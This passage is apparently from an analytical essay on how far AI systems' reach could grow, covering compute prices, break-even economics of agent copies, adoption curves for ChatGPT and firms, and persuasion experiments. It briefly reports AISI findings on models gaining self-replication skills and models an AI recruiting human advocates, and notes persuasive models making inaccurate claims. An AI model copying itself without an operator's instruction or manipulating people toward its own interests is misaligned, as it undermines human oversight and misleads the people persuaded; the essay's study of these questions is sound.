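The rate of 4.6 probably won't last. Epoch expects growth to slow because the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the total can't keep growing faster than the additions to it. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, also improves on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2. Another weakness of the index is that it assumes ideal software. When Epoch tested a GB300 system with Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, it got about half of the calculated speed. If the shortfall is similar for older chips, it affects the estimated level of capacity more than the growth rate.

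The price of a fixed level of performance falls much faster than the number of chips grows, because models also improve. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, Epoch tracked the price per question of models that answer at least 81.25% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Across this test and four others in math, science and games, the price fell 47% per quarter. A small model that does today what only a large one could do last year has fewer weights and needs less memory and arithmetic per answer, so the same chips can run many more instances of it.

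An operator satisfied with last year's abilities can therefore add copies much faster than the number of chips grows. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a company whose compute budget grew that fast spent all of it on running models at a fixed level of ability, and prices kept falling 13-fold a year, it could run about 50 times as many instances after a year, doubling the number every two months.

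Nobody does this, because customers want better models, and developers use much of the gain to run larger models for longer. A multiple-choice test is also weak evidence of whether a cheap model can work on its own for a day. The 50-fold figure is best read as an upper limit for simple tasks, such as sorting emails, where last year's ability is enough.

### When a copy pays for itself

A company can run only the copies it can pay for, however many chips there are. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper about AI agents that earn their own running costs, puts this as a break-even condition:

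R ≥ E

where R is the revenue an agent can expect and E is what it costs to run. Companies with patient investors can ignore this for years, but a copy that earns less than it costs uses up money that could have paid for others.

Breaking even isn't enough for growth. The paper adds a persistence condition that new copies must start faster than old ones disappear. Copies disappear when they crash, when customers cancel, or when operators switch them off. Similarly, a group that wins no converts grows only if births exceed deaths and departures.

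Both conditions hold no matter who controls the money. In the large-scale cases that anyone can observe, a company controls it. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that models are getting better at some of the skills they would need to copy themselves without an operator's instruction, but it cautions that success in simplified tests doesn't show that a model could do this under real conditions.

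Suppose an instance costs $1 an hour, or $730 a month, and customers pay 20% more than that for its work. It then brings in a surplus of $146 a month, so five instances pay for a sixth. If the operator spends the whole surplus on more instances, their number grows by 20% a month and doubles every

ln 2 / ln 1.2 ≈ 3.8 months

A thousand instances become about 8,900 after one year, 80,000 after two and 56 million after five. The doubling time is very sensitive to the surplus:

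| Surplus over cost | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14 months |
| 10% | 7.3 months |
| 20% | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 1.7 months |

If the operator loses 5% of its instances every month, the doubling time rises from 3.8 to 5.3 months. If it loses more than one in six a month, the number of instances shrinks, even though every one of them is profitable.

The growth must also end because the supply of chips is limited. The world's compute grows by about 10% a month, at the long-run average of 3.3 times a year, so an operator whose number of instances grows by 20% a month needs an ever larger share of it. The operator's demand will push up the rent long before it has rented every chip. In this example, the surplus disappears once the price of an instance rises from $1 to $1.20 an hour.

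Falling prices are a more immediate threat. If the price of a given level of AI performance keeps falling by 47% a quarter, it falls by about 19% a month. A month later, customers who pay $876 a month for the instance's work could get the same work for about $709 a month, which is less than the $730 the instance costs to run. The operator can keep its surplus only if its own costs fall as fast, for example by switching to each cheaper model as soon as it comes out. An operator with a long fixed-price contract for chips can still cut its cost per instance this way, since the same chips can run more instances of a smaller model, but it then has to find customers for all of them at lower prices.

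A steady surplus of 20% is a strong assumption. Software companies often earn more than that, but few sell a product whose price halves every three months.

### What agents earn

The cost of $1 an hour in the example is realistic only for a cheap model. Li and Bye estimate that if 20% of the hardware built through 2027 served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The hardware could run 30 to 60 million Claude Fable 5 agents. A fifth of those is 6 to 12 million, so each would have to bring in about $440,000 a year, or $50 for every hour of the day and night. A customer who pays that price needs work worth more than $50 an hour, which is the low end of the $50 to $100 that Epoch assumes for a human software engineer. The agent is a bargain if it does in ten minutes what takes the engineer an hour, but probably not if it spends half its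 time on failed attempts.

The same hardware could run 30 to 60 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If prices followed hardware use, such an agent would cost roughly $1 an hour.

It is much less clear that an agent can earn this money without help. In November 2026 Epoch tested six models on tasks from its staff's work, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch's InnovationEval tests whether frontier models can automate AI research, and Stewart sums up the result as "not yet".

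These tests are recent and use the strongest models, so they are good evidence that an agent can't simply take over a skilled job and collect the salary. They are weaker evidence about earnings in general. Epoch's tasks are research tasks at one small institute, and a client who wouldn't hire an agent may still pay for a first draft that a person corrects, though that person's time adds to the cost. If an agent's work sells for $20 an hour, and each hour of it takes someone paid $60 an hour ten minutes to check, checking uses up half the revenue before the operator pays for any compute.

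Demand for AI that works with people is clearly large. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said that AI now does tasks they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a day, though they may use much less. The full amount would come to about $6,500 a month, nine times the cost of the instance in the example. At OpenAI, the value of the coding agents that researchers use has recently doubled about every month. But OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own model, so this shows how useful its researchers find the agents, not what anyone would pay for them.

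The companies that could run the most copies don't earn the most. Stewart reports Epoch's estimates that Anthropic takes in about $65 billion a year, OpenAI $40 billion and DeepSeek $1 billion. Six leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, together earn about a tenth as much as the two American ones. This is partly because anyone can run an open model such as DeepSeek's without paying its developer. Customers also seem willing to pay far more for an agent that gets difficult work right than for many agents that don't, which limits how much influence an operator can gain from cheap copies.

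It is unclear whether chips or customers will be the tighter limit over the next two years, and Epoch's publications point in both directions. In May 2026 it expected a shortage of compute, because token use by people and firms was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce tokens grew 3.4-fold. In October, Li and Bye warned that revenue could fall short instead. If AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, but the hardware would need 2.6 to 5.3 times as much revenue to earn current prices, even with four fifths of the hardware set aside for other purposes.

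Both growth rates can be right at different prices. The tenfold growth in tokens coincided with steep price cuts, and many of those tokens probably come from small models. If the hardware arrives on schedule and revenue follows its trend, the price of an agent-hour has to fall, so more agents will run but each will earn less. The operator in the example would then pay less for chips, but its customers would also have less to spend. Epoch noted in May that its demand figures do not show the size of the models being used, so the tenfold figure is the less reliable of the two growth rates.

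### Why a thousand copies do less than a thousand times the work

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of hard problems on its first try. If every attempt were independent, ten copies working separately would together solve 97% of the problems. But suppose instead that the model can solve only 40% of the problems, and succeeds at those three times out of four. One copy still solves 30%, but two together solve 37.5%, ten solve almost exactly 40%, and even a million copies cannot solve more than 40%.

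Real models are somewhere between these cases. Operators can make the attempts less alike by giving each copy different instructions or information. Someone also has to pick out the right answer, which is easy for a mathematical proof that a computer can check and hard for a business plan.

Another loss arises when copies work together on one task, since someone has to divide the work and put the pieces back together. Computer engineers describe this with Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, n copies can finish the task faster by a factor of at most

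1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a tenth of a task must be done in sequence, 10 copies are 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 copies are 9.2 times as fast, and no number of copies is more than 10 times as fast. In July 2026 Phil Trammell of Epoch applied a similar idea to AI research. Even if millions of virtual AI researchers did all the research, our ability to divide, coordinate and recombine their work might limit progress. He argued that models of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, leave this factor out.

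The futurist Ramez Naam went further in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026). According to Naam, experiments show that groups of agents solve many problems faster, but that adding agents helps much less with harder problems, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. He found that the gains in these experiments were far lower than published models of AI improving itself assume. The gap was already large at a hundred agents and grew when he extended the curves to a billion. That extension is the weakest part of his case, because nobody has tested anything close to a billion agents, and he says there is less data than he would like.

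Many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe fluids. This is some evidence that adding copies helps, but one success doesn't show how much a tenth of the swarm would have achieved. Noah Smith, the economist who republished Naam's essay on his blog, doubted that it matters much how much extra copies add while the underlying models keep improving at a steady pace. That is a fair point about AI progress as a whole, but it is less helpful to an operator who has a fixed model today and wants to know what the next ten thousand copies will add.

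Copies lose the least efficiency when their tasks are independent. If ten thousand agents each handle a different person's insurance claim, nobody has to divide the work or combine the results, and the last agent is about as useful as the first. But the copies share mistakes, so misreading one clause can affect thousands of claims on the same day. Using this many agents also depends on having enough people and insurers who are willing to let an AI system handle their claims, and adding chips doesn't increase that number.

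## Growth by adoption: how users and institutions take up AI

Long before chatbots existed, companies had to guess how fast people would take up a new product. In 1969 Frank Bass published a model for forecasting first purchases of household goods, and forecasters still use it for many kinds of new products.

### The Bass model

Bass assumed that people start using a product for one of two reasons: they decide to without any prompting from other users, for example after seeing an advertisement, or they see that others already have it. In an equation,

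dU/dt = (p + qU/M)(M − U)

U is the number of users and M is the number of people who could ever become users, so M − U people have yet to start. Each of them has a probability of roughly p + qU/M of starting in a given year. The first term, p, doesn't depend on the number of users. The second term grows with the share of potential users who already use the product, at a rate set by q. If p is zero, this becomes the conversion term in the equation for religious groups, and a product with no users would never gain any.

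In a country of one million people, with p at 2% and q at 80% a year, people initially join at a rate of 20,000 a year, none of them because of other users. Once 25,000 people use the product, they bring in as many newcomers as advertising does, and at 250,000 users they bring in ten times as many.

Bass was forecasting purchases, and a person who has bought a television has bought it for good. Chatbot users can stop, so the equation needs another term:

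dU/dt = (p + qU/M)(M − U) − sU

Here s is the rate at which users stop. If s is 20% a year, about 82% of today's users remain a year later.

| Years after launch | Users if nobody stops | Users if 20% a year stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92,000 | 73,000 |
| 4 | 384,000 | 247,000 |
| 6 | 768,000 | 489,000 |
| 8 | 945,000 | 658,000 |
| 10 | 989,000 | 727,000 |

Both columns follow an S-shaped curve. In the last column, the product gains 46,000 users in its second year, 122,000 in its fifth and only 70,000 in its eighth. The total levels off at about 758,000, when 152,000 people stop using the product each year and another 152,000 start. Growth can therefore end while a quarter of the country isn't using the product. A company can raise this limit by keeping users longer. The limit would be 878,000 if only 10% stopped each year, and about 72,000 if the average user stayed for just one year.

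### ChatGPT's weekly users

OpenAI has announced enough user figures to compare ChatGPT with this curve. The dates and numbers below come mostly from the list in IT之家.

| Period | Weekly users | Added per month | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to March 2025 | 200 to 500 million | 43 million | 5 months |
| March to October 2025 | 500 to 800 million | 46 million | 9 to 10 months |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 800 to 900 million | 25 million | 2 years |
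| February to August 2026 | 900 million to 1 billion | 18 million | 3 years |
| August to September 2026 | 1 to 1.2 billion | 100 million | under 8 months |

From October 2025 to September 2026, the doubling time was about 20 months, twice as long as in the previous six months. Hess (2026) reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* that OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but was still only close to it at the end of July 2026.

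Until August 2026, ChatGPT's user numbers look like the upper half of an S-curve. A curve drawn through the figures for March 2025, October 2025 and August 2026 levels off at about 1.04 billion, which ChatGPT passed within weeks. In the Bass model, the number of users added per month rises to a single peak and then falls, so the jump in late summer means that p, q, s or M changed, or that OpenAI changed how it counts users. The figure was the same in December, so the surge may already have ended.

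OpenAI's account of the growth points to M. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*, quotes Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, as saying that two years ago people came mainly for help with writing and coding, and that they now also look up people and places and ask about money and health. That would make the product useful to people who rarely write or code. But Fry gave no breakdown of the 200 million new users, and this shift happened over a year in which growth was mostly slow. OpenAI's new personal agents, the dots, can't explain the jump either, because only subscribers to the more expensive plans and some businesses could use them until December.

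What about the slow months before that? Saturation, competition and limited supply could each have held ChatGPT back.

Saturation is plausible in rich countries. In Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*, half of American adults said they had used AI in the past week, so the share using it weekly can at most double. Worldwide, though, 1.2 billion users is only about one person in seven.

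Competition probably explains less of the slowdown in ChatGPT's growth. If ChatGPT had kept growing at its mid-2025 pace, it would have had about 1.9 billion weekly users by late September 2026, or 700 million more than it did. Anthropic's 40 million or so customers are a small fraction of that gap. Google can offer Gemini to far more people and may have taken a larger share. But someone who switches to Gemini for most questions still counts as a weekly ChatGPT user if they ask ChatGPT one question a week.

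Limited supply is the least likely reason for the slow growth in the number of users. At Epoch AI's rough figure of 20,000 tokens per user per day, 1.2 billion users need about 280 million tokens per second. That is a small fraction of the 20 billion per second that Epoch estimated the world's Blackwell chips could produce with short prompts. OpenAI owns or rents only some of those chips, but it can also serve people with smaller models. Epoch expects this to happen to everyday users if chips run short, and they would still count as weekly users. A shortage is more likely to lead to usage limits and to agents that only subscribers can use.

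My best guess would be partial saturation if not for September, when the supposed ceiling moved by at least 160 million people in two months. A forecast of ChatGPT's final size from this series is very unreliable.

The number of paying users has grown more steadily. IT之家 lists media estimates of 15.5 million at the end of 2024 and 35 million in mid-2025, then OpenAI's figures of more than 59 million in February 2026 and more than 100 million in December. From February to December, paying users grew by about 70% and weekly users by a third. This matters for influence because paying users are likely to use the product for more things.

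### How many firms use AI

The longest regular series on firms comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any business function" (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), so a firm that uses AI only to draft emails can say yes. In a chart of both versions (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026), between 7% and 13% of firms, depending on their size, said yes to the old question in September 2025. The lines for all sizes start higher under the new question, and the chart includes a warning that the two series are not comparable.

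With the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September and early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. At that rate it doubles about every 21 months. Allen (2026) calculated in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the share under the old wording grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, which is a doubling every 16 months. Firms have predicted their own use of AI fairly well. At the beginning of 2025, around 9% told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI within six months, and about that many were using it by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

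Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. In the Census release of 22 October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

Other surveys give much higher numbers. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had gone through the bank's training program for small businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses an extra set of Census questions from the winter of 2025–26 and weights firms by number of employees.

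| Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, each counted once (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | AI in at least one business function | 18% |
| US firms, weighted by employees (same source) | the same | 32% |
| Individuals in the US, November 2025 (Allen) | generative AI for work | 41% |
| Executives in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | the firm actively uses AI | 69% |
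| Graduates of the Goldman Sachs program, August 2026 (The Tribune) | the business uses AI | 86% |

These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Most American firms are tiny and most employees work for larger ones, which accounts for much of the gap between 18% and 41%. Some of the rest probably comes from staff who use a chatbot without the knowledge of whoever fills in the Census form. The 86% comes from owners who signed up for business training and later answered a survey about AI, so it is weak evidence about the average small business.

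Figures on governments are scarcer. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an essay by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI "daily or several times a week". It also notes that the US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI that summer. The contracts show only that the department intends to use AI, and the survey doesn't show what the employees used it for.

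### Breadth and depth

These numbers measure how many people and firms use AI at all, but AI's influence also depends on how much they hand over to it.

AI use has spread much faster than it has deepened. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed averaged 1.5 hours of AI use a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Of the AI-using businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey, 18% had fully integrated it into their core operations. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62% of people said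 in May 2026 that they used generative AI, but only a quarter of those used it every day.

In Epoch AI's July 2026 survey about ten common work tasks, one in five American workers had given AI a task that once went to a colleague (*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI*, 2026). Epoch counted a task only if AI now does all or nearly all of it. The most common were analyzing data (7.1% of all respondents), reading work documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%).

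AI does part of a task much more often than the whole task. Among people who design software or computer systems, 57% use AI for it, but only 10% let it do all or nearly all of the work. For the other nine tasks, the share who let AI do that much is below 7%.

Workers also reported using 66% of AI outputs as they were or with minor edits, and majorly reworking or mostly redoing 5%. The 66% figure may be the survey's most important number for influence, since an unedited summary determines what its readers know about a document. It doesn't show whether workers approved the output after checking it or didn't check it. Epoch relied on workers' memories and made this comparison only once, so the survey doesn't measure how fast delegation is growing.

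The Goldman Sachs figures show a trend, though only among AI-using businesses in the program. The share using AI for financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, while the share using it to write marketing text fell from 74% to 65%. These owners seem to be shifting their use of AI from tasks where a mistake would be embarrassing toward tasks where it would cost them money.

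A developer's decision can also change depth overnight. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The rise came from OpenAI changing the default, and few of those users had decided to rely on AI for harder questions. Dots are also on by default for Enterprise customers, and the number of employees who give them work would be a good test of how much a default can change use.

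### What slows institutions down

A person can start using a chatbot in a minute, but a hospital that buys an AI tool needs months of meetings, a contract, technicians to connect the tool to its records, and training for its doctors. Institutions adopt AI more slowly for several reasons, and better models remove only some of them.

One is the need to check results. Suppose a report takes an analyst H minutes to write. Checking an AI's draft takes c minutes, and a share e of the drafts are so bad that the analyst has to start again. Using the AI saves time only if

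c + eH < H

If an analyst takes 60 minutes to write a report by hand, needs 15 minutes to check an AI draft, and has to redo three drafts in ten by hand, a report takes 33 minutes on average with AI, a saving of almost half. If the analyst has to trace every number back to its source and checking takes 45 minutes, the average rises to 63 minutes, which is slower than writing by hand. In Epoch's survey, about one in six tasks done with AI took longer than before, although some workers may have spent the extra time doing the task better.

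A better model makes e smaller, but the institution can't stop checking until it has good evidence that e is small in its own work, and gathering that evidence takes time and real cases. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in practice meant that the doctor already suspected an infection.

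Liability adds to the cost of a missed error. If one report in a thousand contains a mistake that costs the firm $100,000, the average cost is $100 per report, more than the analyst's hour is worth. Analysts make mistakes too, so the relevant figure is the difference between their error costs and the AI's. But copies of one model share their mistakes, so a firm may still prefer analysts, whose mistakes are more varied. Doctors and lawyers are also personally responsible under professional codes, while software vendors are not.

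Retraining can take longest, because a firm often has to reorganize its work before it benefits from a new technology. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant new management and different hiring and training. The economic historian Paul David found that for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity's effect was hard to see in productivity statistics. Much of the information an AI system would need about a firm is in employees' heads, so each firm has to do part of the learning itself. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 77% of owners wanted more training and resources.

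### Will adoption take decades?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from such obstacles that AI will transform the economy over decades. They divide the process into four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms decide to use them, and society adapts its organizations, laws and habits. Each step has its own speed limit. A sudden advance in the first doesn't shorten the last. For example, a hospital's liability rules don't change when a model gets smarter. They think even AI systems that improve themselves would face the same limits.

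Their best evidence comes from decisions with serious consequences. They listed about 50 uses of prediction software, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime or whether a child is at risk of abuse. Most of the programs used simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used anything like a modern language model. In the newsletter they add that "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but we can't tell from that how many use it or for what. They dismiss the popular chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months because, they say, it mostly counts people who like to try new things, and they note that growth slowed soon after.

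The last point has held up less well than the others. Growth did slow in 2023, but ChatGPT went from 200 million to 500 million weekly users between August 2024 and March 2025, long after people who were only curious had tried it. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also concludes that people are taking up AI faster than most technologies in history. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such comparisons leave out how much people use AI, and that a personal computer cost far more than a free chatbot.

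The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument comes from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. In an essay, the group argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. There may still be no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which didn't require any hospital to buy it. Doctors can use a language model this way because it is general, unlike a formula that only predicts recidivism. The group also argues that users forgive failures quickly. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions once it was back.

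Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the large numbers for doctors include harmless uses such as transcribing dictated notes. In a survey by the American Medical Association, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% is too large to be noise and probably comes from different questions and different samples of doctors. A doctor who asks for a second opinion still makes the decision. Health care has not been slower than other industries to start using AI, though. In the Census data, the share of health care businesses using AI rose from 18.1% to 27.6% between November 2025 and early October 2026, which is more than the average for all firms.

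The AI Futures Project also thinks that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, and here it has the stronger case. An official could set tariffs on a chatbot's advice after a single session. In April 2025 several news outlets suggested that this had happened with President Trump's tariffs, because popular chatbots proposed formulas similar to the one used. The government denies it, so the example is weak evidence, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

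The essay therefore focuses mainly on three groups of adopters: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few of the usual obstacles because they are lightly regulated, understand the product, and can use a new model before anyone else. If AI sped up their research enough, it could also help remove obstacles elsewhere, for instance by drafting rules and guiding paperwork through a bureaucracy. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could help in this way and think the limits lie outside the technology. They concede they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Another critic, oliviahelens, points out in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that even a slow transformation could be unlike any earlier one, so the speed of adoption doesn't determine how large the change will be.

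So far, the evidence on how deeply ordinary firms use AI supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but AI is spreading across firms faster than their comparison with electricity suggests. If the share of American firms using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau, keeps rising by about eight percentage points a year, it will reach half by the end of 2029, seven years after ChatGPT came out. Many of those firms will use AI for only a few things, though. In the winter of 2025–26, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

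## Persuasion, trust and people who speak for an AI

In the Bass model, some people start using a product because others already use it, and those others need only use it where people can see. Some AI users also recommend a system to friends, defend it against critics or campaign for its rights. If each of these advocates persuaded more than one other person to become an advocate, the system could keep gaining supporters without further effort by its owner.

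### From first contact to advocacy

Advocacy usually starts when someone hears about an AI system or comes across its output. Some of these people go on to use it, and some users come to rely on it, handing it questions or tasks they would otherwise deal with themselves. Some of these reliant users trust it enough to act on its answers without checking, and a few of those promote the system or its interests to other people.

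People drop out at every step between hearing of an AI and campaigning for it. Many who have heard of chatbots have no use for one, and many who try one go back to their old habits after a few poor answers. Most of the generative AI users in the Stanford survey didn't use it every day. People who rely on a chatbot often still check its answers instead of trusting them, because a mistake would be expensive or their employer insists on it. The largest loss is probably at the last step, since hardly anyone campaigns for software, however much they trust it.

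The steps don't always come in this order. An employee may have to use a tool they distrust, and someone can campaign for the rights of AI systems without relying on one.

### When advocates multiply

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Advocates have one too:

R = n · a

Here n is the number of people an advocate reaches before losing interest, and a is the share of those people who become advocates.

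Suppose an advocate reaches 200 people. Of these, 40 try the system, 12 come to rely on it, 6 trust it, and one in ten of those 6 becomes an advocate. Then a is 0.3% and R is 0.6, so ten advocates produce six new ones. A thousand advocates produce 600, who produce 360, and so on. The total, including the first thousand, approaches

1,000 / (1 − 0.6) = 2,500

and the spread dies out. If R is 1.2, the same thousand produce 1,200, who produce 1,440, and the tenth round brings in about 6,200. Above one, each round is larger than the last, so the spread sustains itself until it runs out of people. Hayward's enthusiasts, who have to replace themselves before their enthusiasm fades, face the same threshold.

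Because R is a product, a change at any single step can raise it above one. In the example, R would be 1.2 if one in five trusting users became an advocate instead of one in ten. R also falls over time because the most receptive people join first, so an estimate from a movement's early months will be too high for later months.

Unlike a disease, an AI system can recruit people without any advocate, simply by talking with them. If a chatbot turns 1,000 users a month into advocates by itself, each round of recruiting takes a month, and R is 0.6, the number of new advocates levels off at 2,500 a month. A large number of advocates therefore doesn't prove that R is above one. The chatbot may have recruited most of them, in which case new ones will become rare soon after the developer changes the model.

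### How far a conversation moves people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much an AI can change people's minds in a single conversation. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat, averaging nine minutes, with a model instructed to persuade them. Averaged across the setups, opinions ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than in a control group that had no such chat.

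A chat with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from raw text, could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. Tailoring the arguments to the person's views and background added less than half a point.

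The most effective instruction was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But when its instructions stressed information, the more persuasive version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% otherwise. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

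The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, though. One model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make information up. Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of producing so many claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, a harder test than comparing it with a control group. The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 with 6,923 participants, who didn't know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions.

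| Who did the persuading | How many | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI | six models | about 13 points |

The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The best performer won £1,000. The coaching let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own chats, but their results didn't improve by a statistically significant amount. Among participants who started out opposed to the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person.

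The AI's advantage came from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

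In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with a control chat, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI increased them by about 21 pence, more than three times as much.

These results are strong evidence about text chats between strangers, but weaker evidence about politics or fundraising in general. The researchers paid people to take part, and someone who gets an unwanted campaign message may not spend 14 minutes replying to it. Friends and doctors, whom people already trust, may also be harder for an AI to out-persuade than debaters. For influence on a whole population, getting people to have the conversation probably matters more than being slightly more persuasive.

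### How long the change lasts

Most of the change fades. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants of the later study back, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions again, five to ten months after their chats. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on donations after four and a half months.

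The decay isn't steady. If an effect lost 60% every month, only 0.01% would be left after ten months, but about 14% remained. Part of the change seems to disappear quickly while a small remainder stays, although the two figures come from different studies with different models. It is unknown whether a second conversation adds another 1.9 points or just repeats the first. This matters much more for a chatbot that people talk to every day than for a campaign that reaches each voter once.

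### Why a shifted opinion is not an advocate

An advocate has to act, and a change in people's opinions poorly predicts a change in what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

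However, the models and instructions that changed opinions the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. The instruction to give lots of information was among the best at changing opinions and the worst of eight at getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

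So an AI system that wants more advocates, or whose owner does, would gain more from its satisfied users than from its critics. Even a signature is far from advocacy, because it takes a minute and the signer doesn't have to mention it to anyone, whereas R depends on how many people an advocate talks to, and for how long. These experiments measured opinions, signatures and donations, and none of the causes was the AI itself. They give an idea of how many people an AI can move one step, but they don't provide an estimate of R.

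### Trust from use

AI systems probably gain people's trust more by being useful than by being persuasive, since few people decide how much to trust a system after a debate about policy. For example, someone asks an AI system to fix a spreadsheet, the formula works, and next time they check a bit less carefully.

A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, shows how quickly a good record can add up. If someone starts with no idea how reliable an assistant is and sees it get n tasks out of n right, the chance that it gets the next one right is

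(n + 1) / (n + 2)

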